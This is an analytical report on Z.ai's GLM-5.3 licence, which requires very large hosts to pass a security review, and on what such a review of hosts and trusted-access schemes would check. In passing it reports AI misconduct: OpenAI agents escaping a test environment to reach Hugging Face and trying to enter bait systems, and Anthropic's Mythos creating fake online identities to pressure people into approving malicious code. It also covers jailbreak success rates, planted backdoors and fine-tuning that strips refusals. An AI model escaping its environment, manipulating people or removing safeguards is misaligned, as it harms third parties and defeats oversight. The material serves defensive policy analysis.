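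A contract claim avoids that problem, but Z.ai would need to show that the host had agreed to the terms. Hugging Face lets developers require users to fill in a form or accept conditions before a download, but according to its records, Z.ai left this feature off for GLM-5.3. Z.ai could still argue that the host accepted the licence by using the model, and a company with a large legal department would struggle to claim that it never read the licence. Z.ai would also have to prove a loss. The licence is free, so a host could say that skipping the review cost Z.ai nothing. Z.ai might reply that other cloud companies share revenue with it.

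Z.ai can act on a breach only if it knows about it. A public endpoint is easy to find, but a hyperscaler's internal use isn't visible from outside. Z.ai can't disable a copy that someone has already downloaded. Its other sanctions, such as ending a revenue-sharing deal or withholding early access to the next model, only work against companies that want the deal or the access.

The clause may still work well against the companies it covers, because their lawyers check licences before a product goes on sale and their customers don't want to build on a model they might lose in a court ruling. Hugging Face lists the licence type of GLM-5.3 as "other", so an automatic check that approves only familiar licences should stop and pass the file to a person. The clause doesn't apply to an attacker who runs the weights privately.

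### How other open-weight licences compare

Brand and Lambert note that Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had custom licences before GLM-5.3 did. Both restricted very large companies, defined by users instead of revenue. Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Alibaba set its limit at 100 million. In 2025, many Chinese developers moved to the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences.

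In 2026, the direction reversed for the strongest Chinese models, while Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0. The following comparison uses Brand and Lambert's descriptions:

| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Form of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Groups that operate model-as-a-service and have revenue over $10 billion | Security review |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that run inference or fine-tuning services | Commercial agreement |
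| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold | Commercial agreement |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | None |

MiniMax also prohibits certain uses of M3. Alibaba has released the largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, under a custom licence as well.

Z.ai's clause affects relatively few companies. Brand and Lambert call its $10 billion threshold very high compared with those in similar licences. noze says that no European company of normal size would reach it, and that the licence works like the MIT licence for everyone except hyperscalers. noze also concludes that the clause means GLM-5.3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

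Among these licences, only Z.ai's appears to make approval depend on a security review. A developer that requires a commercial agreement can set a price and refuse anyone who won't pay it, while Z.ai's clause gives the company no right to charge and requires it to set the review's scope and method reasonably. In practice, a hyperscaler has to ask the developer for permission in either case, and AWS's permission came with a revenue-sharing agreement.

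## Security measure or commercial leverage: two explanations of the clause

AWS has Z.ai's permission to sell GLM-5.3 and reportedly shares revenue with Z.ai, but neither company appears to have announced a security review. The purpose of the clause is therefore unclear. Z.ai may want to keep a dangerous model away from careless hosts, or it may want the largest cloud companies to pay for something they used to get free. The purpose affects how much a host's customers can infer from Z.ai's approval. Approval after a genuine review means that someone has checked the host's controls, but a host that paid for permission may have shown Z.ai little about them.

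### The case for security

If Z.ai had kept the MIT licence, a hyperscaler could have added GLM-5.3 to its catalogue on the day the weights came out. Its business customers already have accounts and software connected to its API, so many could have started using the model within minutes. Careless hosting does more damage at that scale. If one customer in 10,000 would misuse the model, a host serving it to 20,000 customers would have two such customers, and a host serving it to two million would have 200.

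The largest hosts can also do the most about misuse. They have the staff to check identities, screen prompts and respond to an alarm at night, while a host with ten employees might have to stop selling the model if it had to do all that.

Z.ai also has to be able to enforce its terms. It can't act on every download, but few companies both host models and belong to a group with more than $10 billion in revenue. These few sell their services publicly and want good relations with developers whose next model they may need.

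A host's controls matter more when the model's own refusals are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so the exact rates call for some caution, but the results are consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks.

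A review could also stop customers from getting around Z.ai's own access rules. Z.ai reserves its models' most sensitive cyber capabilities for verified security researchers and institutions, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), a filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange. Without some control over other hosts, a customer Z.ai had rejected could rent the same model from a cloud company that didn't verify its customers.

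### The case for leverage

Dean Lee set out the commercial explanation in an August 2026 essay. A hyperscaler can run an MIT-licensed model, charge for it and pay the developer nothing. The review lets Z.ai veto that business, or allow it in return for a share of the revenue. Lee argues from incentives, so testing his explanation requires evidence from other sources.

Z.ai's unaudited accounts show that it has a commercial incentive. In the first half of 2026, its open platform and API brought in RMB 825 million, or 86.5% of its revenue, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Z.ai still lost RMB 2.07 billion in that period, more than twice its total revenue of RMB 954 million (about $142 million). A hyperscaler that sold GLM-5.3 without paying Z.ai would compete directly with the business Z.ai now depends on.

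The gross margin on that business was 24.6%, so when a customer spends $100 on Z.ai's API, about $25 is left after direct costs. If the customer moves to a cloud company that owes Z.ai nothing, Z.ai loses that $25. If the cloud company pays Z.ai a quarter of the same $100, Z.ai earns about as much as before without running any computers. A customer who would never have bought from a Chinese company's API is worth even more, because any share of that money is a gain. The actual percentage in Z.ai's agreements may be quite different, but permission to host is clearly worth bargaining over.

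Lee wrote before AWS added GLM-5.3 in October, and the reported revenue share is what his argument would lead one to expect.

Z.ai links security to sales. Its *Interim Results Announcement* states that "open-source and safety are not cost items", because outside confirmation of its security work helps business customers decide whether to adopt its models. A sincere security review could therefore also help sales, and both explanations could be partly true.

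### Testing the two explanations

The explanations differ in which hosts they predict the clause would cover and what it would ask of them.

| Fact | Security explanation | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small hosts are exempt, even with weak controls | Poor fit | Good fit |
| The threshold is revenue | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Z.ai has published no criteria for passing | Poor fit | Good fit |
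| The licence mentions no fee | Good fit | Possible |
| GLM-5.3-Flash carries no condition | Possible | Possible |
| Z.ai delayed the weights by about two weeks | Good fit | Possible |
| AWS reportedly shares revenue | Possible | Good fit |

The exemption for small hosts is hard to explain as a security measure. Hyperscalers already have large security teams, so a review probably adds less there than anywhere else. A small host may accept any payment card and keep no useful logs, yet the clause exempts it. Z.ai couldn't review every small host, but it could have used the licence to require something basic of them all, such as knowing who their customers are. If the review is the only addition to the MIT text, as noze reports, the licence doesn't prohibit cyberattacks. MiniMax's licence for M3 lists prohibited uses. Careful hosts would follow such terms, though criminals would ignore them.

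The exemption makes more sense as a commercial measure. Small hosts have little revenue to share, and Z.ai would spend more on lawyers pursuing each one than it could collect. Small hosts also introduce the model to programmers who may later become Z.ai's customers.

Revenue is a poor measure of how many people a host can reach. Z.ai's own platform had over 7.4 million users when the company published its half-year results, and its first-half revenue was equivalent to about $284 million a year. Another company with the same users and revenue would be at about one thirty-fifth of the threshold. Z.ai could have copied Meta and Alibaba, which had already written licences with thresholds based on users. One argument for using revenue is that large companies publish audited figures for it, while every host counts users differently.

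The absence of a fee supports the security explanation, because Z.ai could have openly required a commercial agreement like those that Brand and Lambert describe for Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. Z.ai has also promised a reasonable review, so it would be awkward to fail a well-run host for refusing to pay. But Z.ai could still gain commercially from its veto, because a host in a hurry may prefer offering a deal to waiting for a decision that has no deadline.

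The exemption for GLM-5.3-Flash is a problem for both explanations. If the clause is meant to collect money from hyperscalers, it is strange that they can sell Flash without paying Z.ai. Z.ai may see Flash as advertising for the larger model, or may expect too little revenue from it, since it prices Flash at a tenth of GLM-5.2. Security could justify the exemption if Flash were much worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than the larger model. But *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Flash chained a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw into an exploit. The test took eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Flash started from public information, which is easier than finding new flaws, but many real attacks also start from public information.

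The two-week delay gave Z.ai time for safety testing. It also meant that for several days Z.ai and its partners were the only sellers of a model that was in the news.

Z.ai has a good reason to keep some details of a review secret, because a host that knew the exact test prompts could block only those. It has less reason to hide which subjects the review covers. The half-year results state that external parties judge the balance between releasing capabilities and limiting risk, but under the licence Z.ai determines the review's scope and method itself. The safety chapter of those results describes the disclosure ledger, free audits for open-source projects and controlled access, but doesn't mention a review of hosts. If Z.ai considered the review an important safeguard, this chapter would have been an obvious place to describe it.

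Commercial interest better explains whom the clause covers, but security is the better explanation for why Z.ai asks for a review when its competitors ask only for a contract.

The security explanation would have strong support if a hyperscaler passed the review and paid nothing, or if one offered a share of its revenue and failed because of weak controls. Lee's explanation would be much more plausible if every approved hyperscaler shared revenue and none had to change its service.

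AWS's earlier dealings with Z.ai could also help distinguish the two explanations. Since March, AWS has sold GLM-5, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence. If AWS was already sharing revenue from GLM-5, it had other reasons to pay, and the clause may have changed little. Z.ai's future licences will provide another test, because a security review for a model with no notable cyber skills would be hard to justify on security grounds.

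Z.ai's motive doesn't determine whether the review works. Even if Z.ai introduced the review to gain commercial leverage, it could still lead a host to fix a serious weakness, provided that someone at Z.ai looked for one.

### Copies and exempt hosts

Even a rigorous review would not cover much of the model's use. The Hugging Face page with Z.ai's model card has shown 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. One set of compressed copies had 74,544 downloads by 2 September, according to noze. These figures include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded the model is smaller, and most of them can't run the full model. But anyone with a complete copy can pass it on or remove the safeguards Z.ai trained into it, and Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the model.

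Exempt hosts make the model available to people who lack the hardware to run it. Featherless AI's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026), a smaller host's page for the model, lists the same prices as Z.ai for fresh input, cached input and output. It also lists a context size of 32,000 tokens, which makes long agent runs harder than with the roughly one million that Cloudflare offers. Other exempt hosts have no such limit. An attacker whom a hyperscaler rejects can therefore switch to a smaller host without paying more.

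The clause could even make security worse for a while. If hyperscalers have to wait months for approval, customers who want GLM-5.3 will go to hosts that don't need approval. Some of those hosts may have excellent security controls, but the clause gives them no reason to adopt any.

### Hugging Face's policy on stripped models

Many of the public copies are on Hugging Face, which could limit their spread by removing them. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that enforcement was uneven.

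In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker published his article on 11 November, another version with its safeguards removed, from the same uploader, was still available, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

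The policy is difficult to apply because it depends on what a model was designed for. A model without safeguards will answer attackers, but also defenders whose legitimate questions a closed model refused. The 6,500 models vary, and the label alone doesn't show that anyone made them for hacking. If Hugging Face relies on descriptions, an uploader can keep the same files online by deleting the word "offensive". Testing each model would be more reliable, but expensive with thousands of uploads.

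Removal would still have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that easy access to such models was "not altogether helpful". Determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but many people who would download a finished copy wouldn't go to that trouble.

Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Nvidia's revenue is far above $10 billion, so if the two companies are now affiliates and either operates a model-as-a-service business, both need Z.ai's review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. The review wouldn't apply to users who download the model from Hugging Face and run it themselves, unless they also met the licence's conditions.

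### What a partial measure and a short delay can achieve

A column published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and concentrate on tightening security in government and business. The argument is convincing in the long run, because hardware improves and nobody can recall published weights.

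Measures that only slow attackers down can still help defenders. If every host checked its customers, some opportunists would give up rather than run the model themselves, and others would be delayed. Z.ai's clause alone does little to deter or delay attackers, because they can use exempt hosts at the same prices.

Holding back the weights, by contrast, denies private copies to everyone outside the developer's chosen partners, including well-funded attackers. But this protection ends on the release date, and the developer can't reverse the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register for the models most capable of exploitation, which the two companies can keep in place for as long as they like.

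A short delay helps most with flaws that already have a fix, because defenders only have to install an update. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit more of these known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months.

The benefit depends on how quickly they do so. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the fix every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after a delay of *d* days is 2^(−*d*/*h*). The table compares Z.ai's two weeks with the roughly 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

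| Time for half of the remaining machines to get the fix | Still vulnerable after 2 weeks | Still vulnerable after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 25% | Almost none |
| 14 days | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 72% | 4% |
| 60 days | 85% | 20% |

Real results would be worse, because some machines never get updates. A two-week delay helps organisations that patch quickly but does little for slow ones, which are often the easiest targets. A company that installs updates once a month has about a 47% chance that its regular date falls within those 14 days. Z.ai gave approximate notice of the release, so such a company could have updated earlier, but only if someone there had followed the news and understood why it mattered.

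Two weeks is too short to fix most unpatched flaws. CERT/CC's usual 45-day wait before disclosure, counted from the launch on 14 August, would have ended on 28 September, a month after the weights came out. Z.ai's own findings show how long repairs can take. The ledger publishes a flaw's details only after the vendor has disclosed and fixed it, and only 53 of the 2,436 findings were public at the launch. The *Interim Results Announcement* dates the full count to the end of June, so maintainers may have had more than six weeks before the launch. That date may be imprecise, since the document also assigns GLM-5.3's August test scores to the first half of the year. It describes 1,097 of the findings as medium or high severity, a lower threshold than the "critical or high" in other accounts.

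Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI likewise treats the gap of several months between closed and open models as time for organisations with access to the closed ones to act. By November, however, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities it had reported.

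Nathan Lambert argues that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but attackers who run the model on their own machines leave no prompts with a host, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote an exploit. It is also poor evidence that the delay worked, since attackers may have needed time to learn to use the model.

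## What a security review of a host would have to check

Z.ai appears to have published no standard for its security review, so a host preparing for one has to infer its likely contents from the risks and from guidance written for other purposes. The closest guidance is an October 2026 paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on the risks of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the paper lists 30 types of risk in five categories and advises on checking a model's origin, testing its safeguards, adding filters and access limits, and watching for new threats after deployment. It was written for organisations that run a model themselves, while a host also sells access to it to strangers. The checks on customers, fine-tuning services, agents' network access, logs, cut-offs and resellers therefore have to be based mainly on the attacks and accidents of the past two years.

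### The weights and their built-in safeguards

A host may be serving a different model from the one it advertises, perhaps without knowing it. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the trigger appeared while the model was running in OpenAI's programming tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. Help Net Security also reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters.

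Ordinary testing would probably miss such a change, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking a cryptographic signature, which shows that a file matches what its publisher released. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

For GLM-5.3, a reviewer could check the host's files against Z.ai's originals by comparing checksums, short numbers that change if a file changes. The host also has to record which version it downloaded, because two honest hosts could hold different files. Hugging Face dates the last change to Z.ai's repository to 4 September, after the release. The reviewer should repeat the check on randomly chosen running servers, since they may use a different copy from the one the host downloaded. A host fails if it can't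 tell which version a server is running, or if one employee can replace the files unnoticed.

Once a host compresses the model, its checksums no longer match those of the original files. If the host kept a record of the procedure, the reviewer can repeat it on the original files and compare the result with the host's copy. Otherwise, the reviewer has to rely on weaker evidence. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines two ways to trace a model's ancestry, one from its weights and the other from its behaviour, though tracing the ancestry correctly doesn't rule out a backdoor.

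Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression, merging and fine-tuning can all weaken a model's safeguards without hurting its performance. CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. That is a sensible way to find configuration errors, but a host's copy could pass the same check even if it no longer refused harmful requests.

A reviewer should send the same harmful requests to the original model and to the host's live service. The live service includes the host's system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the customer's text and might tell the model never to refuse a programming task. Suppose the original refuses 160 of 200 requests and the host's version refuses 110. The refusal rate has dropped by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the host has almost certainly made the model less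 likely to refuse.

The test requests have to include agent work, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. If the original model refuses nothing either, comparing the hosted copy with it can't show whether the host kept the model's safeguards, and the host has to show that its own filters stop the work. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's simulated tests, so a host that fully preserves those safeguards still needs other controls.

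### Customers and fine-tuning

Identity checks stop a banned customer from returning under another name. A reviewer can test them by opening one account with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, opening another with a banned customer's payment details, and using a third account's key from an unfamiliar country. A host fails if an anonymous account can run a hundred exploit-building agents at once. The host doesn't need to ask for a passport from students who want homework help, and it can reserve the riskiest work for a trusted-access scheme.

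Fine-tuning needs a separate check because a customer can use it to train away a model's refusals. Few people have the hardware to do this themselves, but a fine-tuning service supplies it. A reviewer could upload a training file designed to remove refusals and see whether the host rejects it. Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so besides screening uploads, the host should test each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

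A host fails the review if it serves a model with its refusals removed to a customer it hasn't checked. A security company may have a good reason to want such a model. In that case, the host should record who approved the access and restrict the model to that customer.

### Agents with tools

Isolation limits the damage when an agent strays from its task, whether or not its user meant any harm. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's later conclusion that the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had adequate controls but had not applied them to the test environment. A reviewer should examine everywhere a host runs the model, including internal tests, batch jobs and demonstrations.

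Decoys provide good evidence. OpenAI gave its agents difficult tasks and watched whether they tried to enter prohibited systems set up as bait. Without the public service's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra stayed within its task, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. A host's reviewer should care more about whether the network blocks an attempt than whether the model makes one, because a customer may order the agent to try.

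If no agent escapes in 20 independent attempts, the true escape rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 attempts and no escapes, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Even 1% would be too high for a host that runs thousands of agents a day, so the reviewer also has to inspect the network rules directly.

In Z.ai's exploitation tests, the agent could reach only two addresses, one for Python packages and one for Debian Linux packages, noze reports. A host's customers will often need more access than that, but reading a site is much safer than posting to it. AISI said Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Read-only access would prevent an agent from posting under such identities. A host fails this part of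 the review if a new customer's agent can connect to any address by default.

None of this works if the customer supplies the harness, so the reviewer then has to rely on the remaining checks.

### Logs and cutting off a customer

A host that judges requests one at a time and then deletes them would miss an attack split into innocent-looking tasks, like GTG-1002's espionage campaign. Short retention also makes investigations harder. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began, which would have been difficult with only three days of logs.

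A reviewer can test the logs by staging a harmless campaign across several accounts, waiting a month, and asking the host to reconstruct it. The logs may also contain customers' source code and details of flaws still under embargo, which a thief could use to find targets, so the reviewer should ask who can read them, why, and when the host deletes them. One compromise is to delete most full prompts after a few weeks but keep flagged conversations and basic records, such as account, time and tool use, for longer. A host fails if it can't reconstruct the staged campaign, or if any employee can browse customers' prompts.

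Detecting an attack does little good if nobody can stop it. The reviewer should stage another campaign at three in the morning on a Sunday and measure how long the host takes to end it. If the host responded in one hour instead of 24, the attacker in the earlier estimate would complete the equivalent of about 40 attempts instead of 970.

When a host cuts off a customer, it has to stop everything the customer has started. Cancelling an API key may leave agents running on the host's computers, batch jobs in the queue and fine-tuned models in service. A host fails the review if any of these continue, or if nobody on duty has the authority to stop a large customer. It also needs a way to restore access quickly after a mistake, since it might cut off a hospital's security team during an intrusion.

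### Resellers and later changes

Resellers can hide users from the host. Microsoft offers GLM-5.3 in its Azure model catalogue through Fireworks AI, another host (*FW GLM 5.3*). It warns customers that their data will leave its systems and that different compliance rules will apply, so a buyer who relies on Microsoft's certificates also has to check those of Fireworks. Microsoft may not need Z.ai's review for this service if it only relays requests.

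To test a host's control over resellers, a reviewer could buy access through one, break the usage rules in a harmless way, and ask the host to cut off that user alone. If the host can only disconnect the whole reseller, it will hesitate to act, because thousands of innocent customers would lose service. The host's contract with the reseller should require the reseller to check its customers and identify each one to the host by a stable code. A host fails if it doesn't know that a customer is a reseller.

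A review also goes out of date. A host may pass and, a month later, replace the model with a compressed copy, add a web browser to its agents, or relax a filter after complaints. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to track newly found flaws and forms of misuse, modified versions of the model, and changes on the sites that distribute it. They also recommend controls that a company can update quickly, because retraining a model may take longer than attackers need to adapt.

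The host could run a small automatic test after routine changes and call the reviewer back after large ones, such as a new model, tool or fine-tuning service. The reviewer can compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests. If a host changed its filters in March and last tested them in January, it fails this part of the review even if the new filters work.

### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 cover

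Most large hosts already have security certificates. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which part of its business to certify, lists the risks to its information there and chooses controls against them, and an outside auditor checks the result. SOC 2 is an American type of report in which an accountant examines a company's controls against set criteria. These always include security, and can also include availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

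These certificates can save a reviewer a lot of work, because an auditor may already have checked who can enter the data centre, how employees log in, how the company approves software changes and what it does after a break-in. The reviewer still has to read each certificate's scope, because one for a company's storage business may not cover its new AI service.

Neither certificate requires a host to stop a customer from attacking someone else. The auditor checks whether the host protects its own information and its customers' information. An attacker who pays the bill and uses the API as intended doesn't threaten either, so every certified control can be working during the attack.

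ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, comes closer because it requires organisations to consider how their AI systems affect people outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the standards that inform the company's approach. But ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI risks and doesn't specify how many exploit-building requests a host must block.

### OpenAI's rules for Astra and safety cases

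OpenAI's rules for its own work on Astra are a better technical template. In August 2026, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It paused internal work that didn't yet meet these requirements. OpenAI later applied its strictest level to all work involving Astra or other cyber models and began using its models to continuously test the barriers with simulated attacks.

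OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company held back a large training run until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements. Holding back the run is the part of OpenAI's approach most worth copying, because a review achieves little if a host can keep running a service that failed it.

Some of OpenAI's rules don't fit a host of GLM-5.3. Anyone can download the model, so a host doesn't need to encrypt the weights to keep them secret. It still needs to prevent tampering and to protect the private models that its customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI also wrote the rules for work by its own staff, so they don't cover how to vet an anonymous customer.

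A *safety case* could adapt the requirements to each host. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. OpenAI made its own proposal for safety cases in September 2026. A host might claim, for example, that no unverified customer can use its agents to attack an outside network. It would then need evidence that its network blocks such connections, that customers can't change the blocking rules, and that the tests covered every region where it runs agents. The reviewer would look for ways the claim could be false.

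This approach suits hosts that work in different ways, since a host without agent tools doesn't need network rules for them. It also makes irrelevant evidence easier to spot. A SOC 2 report, for example, would support very little of the claim above. But the host writes the argument and can choose a claim that is easy to prove. A host that promises only to block known attack programs can keep that promise and still let an agent write new ones. The reviewer should therefore set the main claims.

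Deciding what counts as enough evidence would still be hard. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, but the ratings are its researchers' best guesses. The report also notes that some techniques need much more study than others.

### A certified host that fails

Suppose a fictional host, Larkfield Cloud, has an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report. It sells a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 to anyone with an email address and a prepaid card. Customers can bring their own harness or run agents on Larkfield's machines with unrestricted internet access.

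| Part of the review | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The copy traces back to Z.ai's files, and two engineers must approve any replacement | Pass |
| Safeguards | The copy refuses as often as the original, but Larkfield has no filters of its own | Fail |
| Identity | A banned customer can return with a new email address | Fail |
| Fine-tuning | Larkfield doesn't offer it | Not applicable |
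| Agent isolation | Customers can't reach each other's data, but agents can reach any outside address | Fail |
| Logs | Access is strict, but Larkfield deletes all prompts after 24 hours | Pass on privacy, fail on investigation |
| Cutting off customers | The night team handles outages and break-ins but can't close an account | Fail |
| Resellers | Larkfield forbids resale and enforces the ban | Pass |
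| Repeat tests | Larkfield tests every change for reliability but none for refusals | Fail |

Suppose an attacker rents 40 agents from Larkfield on a Friday evening and uses them to attack a hospital. Larkfield's certified controls all work as designed. Encryption hides the attacker's instructions from eavesdroppers, access rules hide them from curious employees, and backup power keeps the agents running all night. By the time the hospital complains on Monday, Larkfield has deleted most of the prompts, and it doesn't know the customer's real name.

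Larkfield could fix the network rules first, perhaps in a few days. That would prevent most accidents and stop attackers from using its machines to reach their targets. But a determined attacker could run the same commands from their own harness elsewhere and use Larkfield only for the model's answers. To pass, Larkfield would also need to check its customers, filter their requests and be able to cut off their access. A reviewer shouldn't average the results, since an attacker needs only one route that works.

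### Who should carry out the review

Z.ai knows GLM-5.3 best. It has the results of its unpublished safety tests and may know which tricks get past the model's refusals. However, it sells access to the same model, and doing a thorough review would let it see a competitor's customer checks, filters and perhaps spare capacity. Z.ai could use this to improve its own service or to bargain over a share of the revenue. American hosts may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to show their security weaknesses to a Chinese company.

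An independent auditor could keep those details from Z.ai. But the host usually chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing business. Few auditors know how to test a cyber agent, and a general security firm might spend most of its time on controls that ISO 27001 already covers. Outside oversight of AI developers was also tentative at first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies expressed only an intention to explore accountability mechanisms such as third-party oversight.

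A government institute doesn't depend on the host's fees, and some have strong technical teams. But testing a model is different from testing a host. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, not through any company's API, and cautions that results might differ on those APIs, especially for security and safeguards. A government's jurisdiction is also limited. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that American law can reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but can't easily reach offshore facilities. And Z.ai might not accept an American institute's verdict on an American host, just as an American company might distrust a Chinese institute's verdict.

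Z.ai could avoid some of these problems by sharing the work with an auditor acceptable to both it and the host. Z.ai could publish the review's subjects and pass marks, and give the auditor the test prompts in confidence. The auditor would run the tests and tell Z.ai only which parts the host had passed and what it still had to fix. The licence lets Z.ai determine the review's scope and method within reason, so its wording would not have to change. The host would still have to trust the auditor with its logs, and someone would have to pay for the work, but Z.ai would no longer need to inspect a competitor's systems to learn whether they were safe.

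## Verifying users and limiting what each may do

Once a host knows who its customers are, it can let some do more than others. Under *trusted access*, a student and a professional team that tests banks' defences can use the same model, but the host blocks more of the student's cyber requests. OpenAI and Anthropic run such schemes for their closed models and publish many of the rules. Z.ai has announced one for its most sensitive cyber functions but has published very little about it.

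### From application to removal

Suppose a five-person firm that tests other companies' security wants Claude to write exploits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December, requires an administrator to apply once for the whole firm. She must give the firm's legal name, address and registration number and show her own passport or a similar document, and she may have to take a live selfie.

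She then describes the firm's work and chooses a tier. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, for which Anthropic wants evidence of real security work. Either a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or an accreditation such as CREST is enough. A firm with neither can show that it has existed for a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has recently done a job for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

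The firm must also formally attest that it uses company-controlled devices, limits outbound network connections and checks its employees' backgrounds. The reliability of these attestations depends partly on the firm's honesty.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing these reviews. While it waits, the firm gets the lower tier, Defense Access, if it qualifies. After approval, an administrator must turn on access for individual members of the team named in the application.

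The firm still can't use its new access for clients. This approval covers only the firm's own code and systems, and the firm must apply separately for each service it offers clients, which takes about a week. Clients may receive a finished report but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

The purpose a customer states can affect what the customer may do. In September, before the programme had tiers, Anthropic told a customer at Fintable by email that it had adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the uses the customer had described (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

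Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund or demand more documents, and its terms require customers to report any material change to the information in their application. Neither company's published rules appear to give approvals an expiry date, so a firm could change owners or lose its certified testers, forget to report it, and keep its access. A host could catch such changes by requiring every customer to confirm its details once a year.

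### Four kinds of limit

A host can limit four different things:

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anthropic allows up to 75 people per organisation in its Red Team tier | One of the 75 has bad intentions |
| Which tasks the model will do | Anthropic reserves exploit development for that tier and the one above | A user misuses a permitted task |
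| Which targets an agent may reach | OpenAI advises customers to run security agents without open internet access | The user copies the exploit and runs it elsewhere |
| How much the model may run | A host allows five simultaneous runs per account | The attacker needs only a few runs |

A user who is allowed to write exploits with a model may not be authorised to attack a particular server. The model can't verify from a prompt whether the user owns the server, and an attacker can claim permission as easily as an honest tester. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this mainly by contract. OpenAI's terms prohibit unauthorised access, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

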